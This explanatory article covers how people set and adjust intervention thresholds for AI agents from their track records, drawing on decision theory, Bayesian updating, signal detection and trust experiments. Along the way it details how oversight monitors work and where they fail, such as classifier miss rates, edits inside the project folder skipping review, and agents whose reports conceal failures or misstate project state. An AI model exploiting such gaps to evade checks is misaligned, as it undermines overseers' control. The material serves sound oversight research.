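# How human overseers set intervention thresholds for AI agents given recent performance

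## What an intervention threshold is

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Checking every action would take up much of the time an agent saves, so the people who supervise agents tolerate some error. An *intervention threshold* is the level of error, estimated or observed, at which they step in. They can revise this threshold as the agent succeeds or fails.

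Suppose a coding agent has completed 40 tasks for a developer without a mistake. On the 41st, she asks for a longer timeout in the test configuration, and the agent edits the production configuration instead. She notices and undoes the change. For task 42, she could carry on as before, since one slip in 41 is a decent record. She could also read each edit before it takes effect, or do the configuration work herself from now on. If her colleagues use the same agent, somebody might ask whether to switch it off for the whole team until they know what went wrong. The 41 results aren't enough to choose among these options, because the choice also depends on how much harm a wrong edit would do, how much time and effort checking takes, and how likely she is to notice the next mistake.

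Guidance on agents already assumes that supervisors will adjust their intervention thresholds based on an agent's performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, and it advises developers to use performance data to decide when to do so. The hard part is deciding how much reliability an agent must demonstrate, and for which actions.

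### Overseers and the ladder of interventions

An *overseer* is the person or team with the authority to check, stop or reverse what an agent does. The overseer also needs the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which describes oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention. With agents, the overseer is often just the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this user is pursuing their own goal while also granting permissions, judging the agent's steps and trying to foresee the consequences.

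An *intervention* is any act that limits an agent's independence. The mildest is to refuse a single action. With manual approval, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user can refuse that action while the rest of the task continues. A user can also interrupt the agent, which stops the work in progress, or take direct control of the task. In both cases, *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises the question of whether an agent in the middle of an action should abort at once or finish the current step.

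A stronger intervention is a *pause*, which stops the agent, or one of its functions, until some condition for resuming is met. A *rollback* can mean returning the agent to an earlier version or configuration, or it can mean undoing what the agent did. Restoring last month's version of a coding agent does not bring back a database that this month's version deleted. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may be ineffective for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions. So far, the law has focused on the power to stop an agent. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure on high-risk systems, but it sets no error rate at which anyone must use it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies this as the only place in the Act that requires a built-in capacity to halt.

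An overseer can also loosen control. The simplest way is to turn on *auto-approve*, a setting that lets an agent act without asking the user to approve each action. The same person may loosen one kind of control and tighten another. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic usage figures in which experienced users auto-approve more and also interrupt more. It therefore makes little sense to discuss someone's threshold without naming the intervention.

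A user decides whether to intervene in a single session, while a team decides for a whole deployment. Gaube and colleagues call these real-time and systemic oversight, and add another layer for legal compliance. In their hospital example, a radiologist who sees that an AI tool has misread a head scan overrides that one reading. If the misreadings form a pattern, a clinical lead may suspend the tool for the affected conditions, or a committee may restrict it to certain patients.

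The same error rate can look quite different to a single developer and to a team running a large deployment. One wrong edit in 41 is a small nuisance to a developer who can undo it in a minute. In a deployment that handles 10,000 tasks a day, it would mean about 240 wrong edits a day, some of which users would not notice. The team has far more data than the developer but usually knows less about any particular case. It can also set rules that apply to every user's sessions. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, an automated classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Under limits that Anthropic chose once for all users, the software hands the decision back to a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

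### A changed estimate and a changed tolerance

Say the developer starts to read every edit after the mistake on task 41. Before the mistake, she thought the agent went wrong about 1 percent of the time, and she was willing to accept 2 percent. The mistake may have raised her estimate to 3 percent. Or she may still estimate 1 percent, but have realised how much damage a wrong production setting could have done, so that she will now accept only half a percent. In both cases her estimate now exceeds her tolerance, and an observer sees the same change from skimming edits to reading them.

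Watching her for longer would not necessarily help, because her choice depends roughly on the chance of an error multiplied by the time lost to it. Someone who expects errors on 1 percent of tasks, at 100 minutes each, and someone who expects them on 2 percent, at 50 minutes each, both expect to lose one minute per task. If checking takes them the same time, they will check in the same situations. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), a paper in economic theory, shows more generally that any set of choices that fits one belief can fit another equally well if the assumed values are changed suitably. Researchers therefore need more than choices to identify beliefs. They can, for instance, ask people for their estimates, or change the stakes while holding the agent's record constant.

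Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may think errors are rare, or that errors are common but minor. The rate could also reflect approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In that case, it would have little to do with how many errors they expect or are willing to tolerate.

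If the developer's estimate of how likely the agent is to make an error has changed, more evidence about the agent could change it back. If her tolerance for error has changed, more clean tasks may rightly not change her mind, and an easy way to undo bad edits would probably help more. Practical advice tends to mix the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five considerations for deciding when an agent needs human review. Reversibility, scope and cost mostly bear on how much error to tolerate, whereas the agent's confidence and the novelty of the action bear on how likely an error is. The guide recommends that a human approve every irreversible action, such as deleting files or making a purchase, which means tolerating almost no error however good the agent's record is.

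### Misses and false alarms

An overseer who has settled on a tolerance still has to judge particular actions from imperfect evidence, and she can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful action, or a real deterioration in the agent, that she lets pass. A *false alarm* is an intervention when nothing was wrong. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) calls these errors "missed intervention" and "bad intervention".

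Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, explains why misses and false alarms are linked. Suppose the developer's suspicion of each edit falls on a scale from 0 to 10. Sound edits average 3 and harmful ones average 6, each with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the two groups overlap. If she intervenes only at 6 or above, she misses half the harmful edits and stops about 2 percent of the sound ones. If she lowers the threshold to 4.5, she misses only 16 percent of the harmful edits but stops 16 percent of the sound ones. If 10 of every 1,000 edits are harmful, she then catches about eight of them and intervenes needlessly some 157 times. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) states that nobody can reduce misses without increasing false alarms if the evidence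 stays equally ambiguous.

The theory separates two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer tells harmful actions from sound ones, which in the example is the distance between the averages relative to the spread. The *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which she intervenes. Better monitoring raises sensitivity and can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the criterion reduces one kind and increases the other. The best criterion depends on sensitivity, how common harmful actions are, and how good or bad each outcome is. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives formulas for computing it. Estimate and tolerance therefore both affect the criterion, and an overseer made warier by either will act on weaker suspicion.

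Anthropic's tests of auto mode measured the tradeoff between false alarms and misses. The classifier has a fast first stage, instructed to err toward blocking, and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, and missed 6.6 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4 percent and misses rose to 17 percent, though about 9 misses in 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the two stages together are better at telling overstepping from harmless actions (d′, the standard measure of sensitivity, is roughly 3.6 against 2.9), but they miss more because they block only on much stronger evidence. Anthropic considers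 the result a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission checks, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

Counting both errors also helps explain a change in an overseer's behaviour. Suppose the developer catches fewer bad edits in her second month than in her first. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025), a paper on how attention declines during long watches, shows why the catch rate alone is ambiguous. If her false alarms have risen, she has become worse at telling good edits from bad. If they have fallen too, she probably now demands more evidence before she objects, as she would if her trust were growing. If her false alarms were already close to zero in the first month, the two explanations are very hard to separate. The same question arises when the overseer is a language model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesises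 that longer accounts of an agent's working make such overseers more likely to reject work, including sound work, without necessarily making them better or worse at spotting errors.

### Why recent performance is an imperfect guide

*Recent performance* means the agent's successes and errors over a stated recent period or number of tasks. Forty tasks without an error rule out less than one might expect. An agent with a true error rate of 7.5 percent would still complete 40 tasks without an error about one time in 23. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for an event's rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases with no event, which for 40 tasks is 7.5 percent. The mistake on task 41 does not narrow the range much, because one error in 41 is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from less than 0.1 percent to nearly 13 percent. *ANI-Gamut*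 (2026), a reliability benchmark for agents that work with networks, applies the same rule and concludes that asserting a damage rate below 1 percent takes a few hundred runs without damage.

All of this assumes that someone would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads that a trial saw no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. How thoroughly someone looked matters for agents too, because users read quickly and, as Mitchell and colleagues note, an agent's own reports can conceal its failures. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6 percent refused it. If the developer caught errors at that rate, she would notice about one in seven, though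 her case is not quite the same because she was looking after her own project and the testers were not. Automated checks have gaps too. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that version control makes them easy to review later. If the production configuration were in that folder, the wrong edit on task 41 would have passed.

The overseer also has to judge whether task 42 resembles the first 40. Cancro and colleagues observe that even an agent with 99 percent accuracy in testing leaves its supervisor unsure whether the present case is the one in a hundred, or whether the test covered this kind of case at all. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on one type of task from one that fails equally often but at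 random. If the agent always fails on configuration files, the developer can take those away and let it keep its other tasks, but random failures leave her no such easy boundary to draw. An average also hides severity, because it counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each.

Finally, the agent itself may change. Providers release new versions, and an old version's record is only limited evidence of how the new one will perform. Higher scores on capability tests are weak evidence that the new version is more reliable. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. An update can also introduce new failures. After Anthropic strengthened the auto mode classifier against simulated attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier caught about half of the attacks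 it had previously missed, but it began to miss about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. The update was a clear improvement overall, though not for a user whose work resembles the 2 percent. Overseers therefore face a tradeoff, because a longer record contains more observations, but more of them come from versions of the agent that are no longer running.

Evidence about where people set their thresholds comes from decision theory, laboratory experiments, experiments with coding agents, logs of real use, surveys, written rules and incident reports. In an experiment, researchers can set the agent's track record and ask participants for their estimates, but the damage is usually simulated. Logs cover decisions with real stakes but omit what the user believed, and written rules specify a tolerance without showing whether anyone kept to it. Each kind of evidence therefore needs to be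 interpreted alongside the others.

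## Theory: how much a run of successes or errors should change tolerance

### When a check is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a simple rule for when to check an agent's work. Suppose a check costs *C* and catches a share *e* of the agent's errors, and each error that gets through costs *L*. If the agent makes an error with probability *p*, leaving a task unchecked costs *pL* on average. Checking it costs *C*, plus *p*(1 − *e*)*L* for the errors that the check misses. Checking is cheaper when *peL* is greater than *C*, so the overseer should check when

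*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

If a check costs $2 and catches 80 percent of errors, and an error costs $100, the threshold error rate is 2/(0.8 × 100), or 2.5 percent. If an agent errs on 1 percent of tasks, checking would raise the average cost of a task from $1 to $2.20. If it errs on 5 percent, checking would lower the average cost from $5 to $3.

The agent's record does not appear on the right-hand side, so a run of successes or errors should normally change only the overseer's estimate of *p*. An error changes the threshold itself only if she learns something about *L* or *e* from it. If the developer learns from the wrong production edit that such a mistake could cost $400 rather than $100, her threshold falls to about 0.6 percent. An error that slips past a check suggests that *e* is lower than she thought, which raises the threshold because a check that catches less is worth less. At the 13.6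 percent catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, the threshold would be nearly 15 percent. At that point she needs a better check or an agent with fewer permissions.

Under this rule, an overseer checks nothing if she estimates the error rate at 2.4 percent and everything if she estimates it at 2.6 percent. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that such jumps are a general feature of delegation when verification is costly. In their model, a worker chooses how often to delegate to an AI system and how hard to verify its output, and a tiny difference in skill at catching errors can flip the best choice from delegating with checks to delegating without any. Two sensible people with the same agent and the same record may therefore behave differently. They may also differ because they bear different shares of the loss. An employee who would bear only half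 of the $100 loss has a threshold of 5 percent, so she will rationally check less than her employer would like.

Overseers can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile at error rates above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85 percent, and each tenfold increase above that threshold adds about 11.5 minutes to the best checking time. At any error rate above the threshold, an overseer who checks for the best time still lets errors through on 0.85 percent of tasks. A better agent therefore saves the overseer time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate falls below the threshold and checking is no longer worthwhile.

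Underestimating the agent's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. With the same numbers and an agent that errs on more than 8.5 percent of tasks, an overseer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses 33.5 minutes per task on average, including the time lost to missed errors. One who believes it is ten times too high loses about 7 minutes. This difference is a reason to lean towards caution, apart from any psychological ones, at least while the overseer keeps using the agent.

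Lijo tested part of this theory on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked short financial briefs against company filings. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it looked up either nothing or everything in 96 percent of its reviews, and it switched from nothing to everything at an error rate between 2 and 5 percent. In another condition, Lijo told it that 3 percent of briefs had errors when 30 percent did. It then missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Adding a warning that the stated record was unverified hardly helped. A model that is given these time values in its prompt isn't much of a guide to human behaviour, but many teams now use such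 reviewers to check other agents, and a track record that understates errors would make them check too little.

### How a record should move the estimate

Bayes' rule determines how far a record should move the estimate of *p*. The usual way to apply it to successes and failures is to start from a Beta distribution. An overseer with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior reasons as if she had already watched *a* + *b* runs and seen *a* errors. After *n* real runs with *f* errors, her estimate becomes

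(*a* + *f*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

Two hypothetical overseers both expect errors on 1 percent of runs. The first has a Beta(2, 198) prior, equivalent to 200 earlier runs, perhaps because she has used closely related agents for months. The second has a Beta(0.2, 19.8) prior, equivalent to only 20. Both then see one error in ten runs. The first overseer's estimate rises to 3/210, or 1.4 percent, and the second's to 1.2/30, or 4 percent. With a threshold of 2.5 percent, only the second should start checking. Neither should conclude that the agent fails 10 percent of the time, even though that is the error rate in these ten runs.

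People who disagree about how to react to an error may therefore agree about the error and its consequences, and differ only in how much they thought they knew beforehand. To account for this, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) repeats the Beta calculation for a set of priors and reports the range of estimates. For the two overseers, the estimates range from 1.4 to 4 percent. The threshold lies within that range, so ten runs are not enough to show whether the error rate is above the threshold for anyone who can't say which prior is right.

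The timing of an error matters as well. If the second overseer sees her first error on run 41, as the developer did, her estimate rises only to about 2 percent and she can carry on without checks. If she sees it within the first ten runs, she should check, and it will take 18 further clean runs to bring her estimate back down to 2.5 percent. (Slightly more, in fact, because her checks catch only 80 percent of errors and some of the "clean" runs may not be.)

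Errors should also count for much more than successes when errors are rare. At an estimated error rate of 1 percent, one error raises the estimate 99 times as much as one success lowers it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that people who worked with automation showed negativity bias, meaning that a failure lowered their trust by more than a success raised it. The arithmetic implies that some imbalance of this kind is correct, so it is evidence of bad reasoning only if it is larger than the error rate warrants.

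All of these calculations need a count of the agent's own errors, including those that a reviewer corrected. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls what happens when overseers judge an agent by the corrected work "masking". In its example, the agent is right about two thirds of the time and the reviewer catches 70 percent of its errors, so 90 percent of the finished work is right. If a manager mistakes the 90 percent for the agent's own accuracy and cancels the review, the error rate will rise from 10 percent to about 33 percent. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's performance from the reliability of the agent together with its oversight. An overseer deciding whether to stop checking needs to know the agent's own performance, although customers care about the combined reliability.

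Old results should also count for less than new ones, because the agent and its tasks change. In Azevedo's model, past evidence loses relevance at a constant rate, and the estimate drifts back towards the prior unless new results arrive. A simple version would reduce the weight of every past run by 1 percent each time a new run is added. The whole record could then never carry more weight than 100 new runs, however long the agent had been in service, which is a serious limitation when the errors of interest are rare.

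### Clean records and rare, severe errors

An overseer who does not trust her prior can instead work out which error rates the record rules out. An agent with error rate *p* completes *n* independent runs without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *n* gives roughly 3/*p*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean runs, the overseer can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. She needs about 120 clean runs for the 2.5 percent threshold and 352 for the 0.85 percent threshold in Lijo's example. Someone must check each run before she can count it as clean.

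Shorter tests often pass skills that still fail occasionally. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, required certain skills to complete 100 test episodes without aborting. A skill that aborts 1 percent of the time would pass that test 37 percent of the time, and one that aborts 3 percent of the time would pass 5 percent of the time. Seven skills had no aborts in the test or in a further check, but one later aborted in use. A rerun of four borderline cases on 300 new layouts was more informative. All four succeeded 96 to 97 percent of the time, but their abort rates were close to zero for some, about 1 percent for another, and 3 to 4 percent for the worst.

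A standard of 95 percent confidence is probably too strict when errors cost little. The cost rule uses the expected error rate, and both overseers in the earlier example expected 1 percent before the first run, so neither had reason to pay for 120 checks at $2 each. The bound is more useful when an overseer has no prior she could defend to a colleague, or when the loss from an error is large enough that a wrong prior would be disastrous.

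When losses are large, however, the required number of runs becomes impractically large. Suppose that an error would cost $100,000, and that the check still costs $2 and catches 80 percent of errors. The threshold is then 0.0025 percent, or one error in 40,000 runs, and it would take about 120,000 clean runs to show that the agent's error rate is below it. At 50 tasks a day, that is more than six years, and the provider will have replaced the agent many times by then. Bayesian updating doesn't solve this problem. After 300 clean runs, the first overseer from the earlier example would estimate an error rate of 0.4 percent and the second 0.06 percent, both far above the threshold. For severe errors, a good recent record is therefore almost irrelevant to whether to check. The overseer can check every action of that kind, or she can reduce *L* with backups and narrower permissions. This arithmetic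 supports the advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* to have a human approve every irreversible action.

How much a record should change tolerance also depends on how many runs will follow. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that an agent's failure to complete a dangerous multi-step task in single attempts is little evidence of what it would do over a long campaign of attempts. The same holds for ordinary errors. An agent that errs on one run in 1,000 has about a 74 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a mistake, but a 63 percent chance of making at least one over the next 1,000.

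### Why clustered errors justify a stronger response

The analysis so far assumes that errors are independent, so an overseer who sees a mistake on one step learns about the agent in general but nothing specific to the next step. This assumption is often doubtful for agents. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file and then misread the results of that edit.

Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of steps in normal conditions, and an error raises the chance of another on the next step to 10 percent. The excess over 1 percent then halves with each further step, so the chances over the next four steps are 10, 5.5, 3.25 and 2.1 percent. An overseer with a threshold of 2.5 percent should check the next three steps and then stop. An overseer who assumed that errors were independent might not check at all, because one error in a long record would barely change her estimate of the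 error rate.

Clustering also makes each error more harmful. If each error causes 0.5 more errors on average, and those cause more at the same rate, one original error leads to two in total, counting itself. Catching it early avoids the loss from both, which halves the intervention threshold. This argument only works if the first error causes the later ones. If errors cluster because some tasks are hard, fixing the first won't prevent the second, although the first is still a good time to start checking.

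Clustered errors are weaker evidence about an agent's long-run error rate than the same number of independent errors. Five errors from one misunderstanding are closer to one independent failure than to five. An overseer should therefore lower tolerance sharply after a cluster, but only briefly unless clusters keep recurring.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, looked for this pattern in records of real agents. They used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The rate of errors at time *t*, which statisticians call the intensity, is

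λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *s*),

where μ is the baseline rate, the sum runs over the times *s* of all earlier errors, and φ describes how much an error raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The model has two kinds of error, each of which can raise the rate of the other. An action error is an invalid action, and a state error is a false claim about the project. In one session that Yan and colleagues describe, a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, and three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing although it had already inspected the source code that contained it.

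Yan and colleagues' first dataset, AgentLogs, records the activity of GitHub coding agents. They used 163 sessions from five software repositories, fitting their models on 85 and testing them on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. They compared the Hawkes model with one that used the same background information but left out earlier errors. The Hawkes model predicted the timing of errors better by 10.0 nats, a unit of log-likelihood (90 percent interval 3.0 to 17.6). Averaged over the 52 errors, this is equivalent to assigning each one a probability about 20 percent higher. The second dataset, ODCV-Bench, contains 950 runs by 12 models on tasks with conflicting goals. It has no timestamps, so they predicted whether each decision would contain a technical failure, such as a malformed tool call. Including earlier failures again improved the predictions, by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (90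 percent interval 1.9 to 7.0).

These gains are real but modest, and the evidence from AgentLogs is limited. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error, and only 23 errors came after an earlier one in the same session. On a previous split of the same data, with 26 test sessions, the 95 percent interval for the timing gain included zero. The labels were provisional, and the memory model did slightly worse in one of the five repositories. ODCV-Bench provides more evidence, with 111 failures that followed an earlier failure in the same run. The two tests make it likely that a recent error is a warning sign of another. Neither could establish that the first error caused the next, or that human intervention would have prevented it.

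### When to take over and when to hand back

The rest of the work by Yan and colleagues simulates what an overseer should do if errors do cluster. The project is always in one of two modes. In the first, a human directs the work with AI assistance and decides how much effort to spend on checking. In the second, the agent works alone with only a small automatic safeguard. Human control costs more, and every switch adds a further cost. The overseer tries to maximise the value of the project minus these costs and a penalty for instability. She controls how urgently to switch but not the exact moment, so the model does not cover emergency stops.

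Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy for this problem, giving it a fading memory of past errors as input. On their combined measure of benefits and costs, where higher is better, the policy scored −93.6 when the agent started in control, against −98.1 for leaving the agent alone throughout. When the human started in control, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for permanent human control. Without the fading memory, a policy trained the same way scored −97.2 when the human started in control, which was worse than permanent human control. The policy needed information about how recent the errors were as well as how many had occurred.

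The most useful results show how much time the trained policy spent under human control when Yan and colleagues changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Human time, agent starts | Human time, human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Clustering half as strong | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Clustering 1.5 times as strong | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labour cost 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% |
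| Human labour cost 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Switching fee doubled | 43.0% | 82.5% |

The amount of time a project spends under human control depends heavily on numbers that few overseers know. Halving the strength of clustering almost eliminates human control, and raising the fixed cost of human control by 25 percent has nearly the same effect. Doubling the switching fee instead tends to keep the project in whichever mode it started in, because a small change in risk no longer justifies a handoff. If handoffs take an overseer significant time, for example to work out what the agent has been doing, the overseer therefore has a reason to take over at one level of risk and hand back only at a clearly lower one.

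Only the two prediction tests rest on data from real agents. Yan and colleagues assumed the costs, the damage that errors do and the effect of checking. In the simulation, checking weakens the knock-on effect of past errors but never prevents an original one, which limits what the human can achieve. The baseline rate alone produces 4.8 errors per simulated project, and the average totals across all conditions ranged only from about 4.9 to 6.2. The simulated overseer also notices every error at once, whereas real overseers miss many and find others late, by which time the risky period may be over. The simulation supports taking more control after a burst of errors and giving it back as the burst recedes, but its percentages are not suitable for use in a policy. A pause triggered by a simple count of recent errors is a cruder way to use the same information.

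### How often to confirm the steps of one task

Within a single long task, the overseer must decide how many steps to let the agent take before checking its work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use commercial agents. Most checked the result at the end. If it was wrong, they searched the history from the beginning for the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

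Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that minimises the expected time to finish a task correctly. Each step has its own probability of success, and after one error every later step counts as wrong until the user corrects the error. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next look after step *j*. She spends some time confirming the state at *j*. If steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all correct, which has a probability equal to the product of their success rates, she moves on. Otherwise the first error happened at one of those steps, *m*, and she must inspect each step up to *m*, explain the correction, and wait for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*. The model weights the time for each possible *m* by its probability and adds up the results. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the best next checkpoint from every starting point.

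The cost rule still applies, except that both *p* and *L* grow with every unchecked step. An agent that gets 93 percent of steps right has a 30 percent chance of making at least one error in five steps, and the later an error is found, the more steps there are to inspect and redo. In a simulated 16-step task, the best plan was to check after almost every step when the success rate per step was 70 percent or less. The number of checks fell quickly once the success rate rose above 80 percent, and at 99 percent a single check at the end was best. A modest improvement in an agent's record can therefore justify a large reduction in checking, but only within a certain range of success rates.

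To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 participants supervise a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5 percent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The checkpoints saved about 29 percent of the time when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but they made the task 4.5 percent slower when it came late.

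The study probably overstates the average time saved. All the trials in the comparison contained an error; each participant also did one error-free trial, but only so that they wouldn't expect a mistake every time. Under the success rates that Zhou and colleagues used in the model, about a third of tasks would have no error, and on those the extra checks only add time. They also assume that users always recognise a wrong result and can find its source, but in 5 of the 40 trials with commercial agents, users failed to identify an existing error. Because the model counts only time, it also doesn't account for mistakes that cannot be undone.

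The study did not test how the schedule should change with the agent's record. Success rates stayed fixed for each type of task, so participants never saw an agent earn longer intervals between checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest Beta updating for each step's success rate, with benchmark results as the prior, but they do not say how much weight the prior should get, which is what the two overseers above disagreed about.

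### When an agent out of use yields no evidence

Bayesian updating corrects a mistaken estimate only if new results keep coming in. An overseer who checks an agent more after an error keeps learning about it, but one who stops using it doesn't. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named the resulting bias the hot-stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. People who repeat what has worked and drop what has failed will correct their overestimates through continued use, but their underestimates tend to last because they stop using what they underrate.

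The effect can be large even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose overseers with the weaker prior, Beta(0.2, 19.8), abandon the agent instead of checking it once their estimate of its error rate passes 2.5 percent. A single error in the first 27 runs is enough to make them abandon it. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent, which is comfortably acceptable, makes at least one error in 27 runs about 24 percent of the time. So roughly a quarter of these overseers would abandon a good agent, and they would never learn that it was good because they would no longer see its results.

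*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias appears even when a bad impression only makes someone try an option less often, rather than abandon it. Cautious rules can have a similar effect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers users who delegate a type of task only when they have strong evidence that it is safe. These users delegate less than they would if they knew the true error rates, and what they learn depends on what they have already delegated. Lijo argues that excessive distrust is the less harmful mistake, but leaves out this harm by assuming that the overseer keeps using the agent.

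According to Denrell and March, slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias but also makes people more likely to persist with bad options. A more targeted solution is to run a limited number of trials after the agent has failed. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats repeated delegation as a bandit problem, in which someone chooses among options while still learning how good they are. In its preliminary simulations, a standard algorithm that rates little-tried options optimistically moved towards the best delegation policy. According to the paper, trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. For the overseer whose estimate had reached 4 percent, the trials would be cheap. Each checked run costs her $2, plus 80 cents for errors the check might miss, and 18 clean runs would bring her estimate back to the threshold.

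If even checked trials are too risky, the agent can work on real tasks in the background while its output has no effect, which is known as shadow running. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a version of this within a staged route to autonomy. The agent first only observes, then writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews every draft. Later, its outputs can take effect once a human approves them, and it acts without approval only at the last stage. The framework calculates the share of recent outputs that needed correction for each skill, and records an explicit human authorisation. Counting corrections rather than errors in the finished work avoids the masking problem that Azevedo describes, provided the supervisor spots the errors.

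However, if a human does the real work during shadow running, the agent never has to continue from its own mistakes, so errors that would have caused further errors look isolated. The rule of three also still applies. Reviewing 120 clean drafts at $2 each is worth the $240 if the overseer wants to know that the error rate is below 2.5 percent. For the error that costs $100,000, she would need 120,000 clean drafts, and reviewing them would cost $240,000.

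## Laboratory experiments on trust after automation succeeds or fails

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992) in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

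Some imbalance is rational when faults are rare, and two faults in 60 trials are too few to show whether people overreact. Later experiments included far more failures and measured the response to each one.

### What a single failure costs

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports an experiment with 75 adults, most of them in their twenties. They looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then completed 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. On each trial they first answered alone, then saw the recommendation of an automated aid and gave a final answer. After learning whether that answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

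| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trials that differed only in the aid's advice showed a negativity bias. When both of the participant's answers were right, trust fell 3.7 points after bad advice and rose 1.2 points after good advice. When both were wrong, it fell 4.2 points and rose 1.6 points. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by its standard deviation) were moderately large, at 0.62 and 0.66.

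So a failure changed trust roughly three times as much as a success. If people's trust were just an estimate of the aid's reliability, it would fall 2.3 times as much after a failure as it rose after a success with the 70 percent aid, 4 times as much with the 80 percent aid and 9 times as much with the 90 percent aid. By that standard the participants did not overreact to failures, and those with the 90 percent aid may have reacted too little. Reliability had no significant effect on the size of the adjustments, but with about 25 people per group, an effect could easily have gone undetected. Participants with less reliable aids still ended up trusting them less because those aids failed more often. After the last trial, trust averaged 57 with the 70 percent aid, 74 with the 80 percent aid and 82 with the 90 percent aid.

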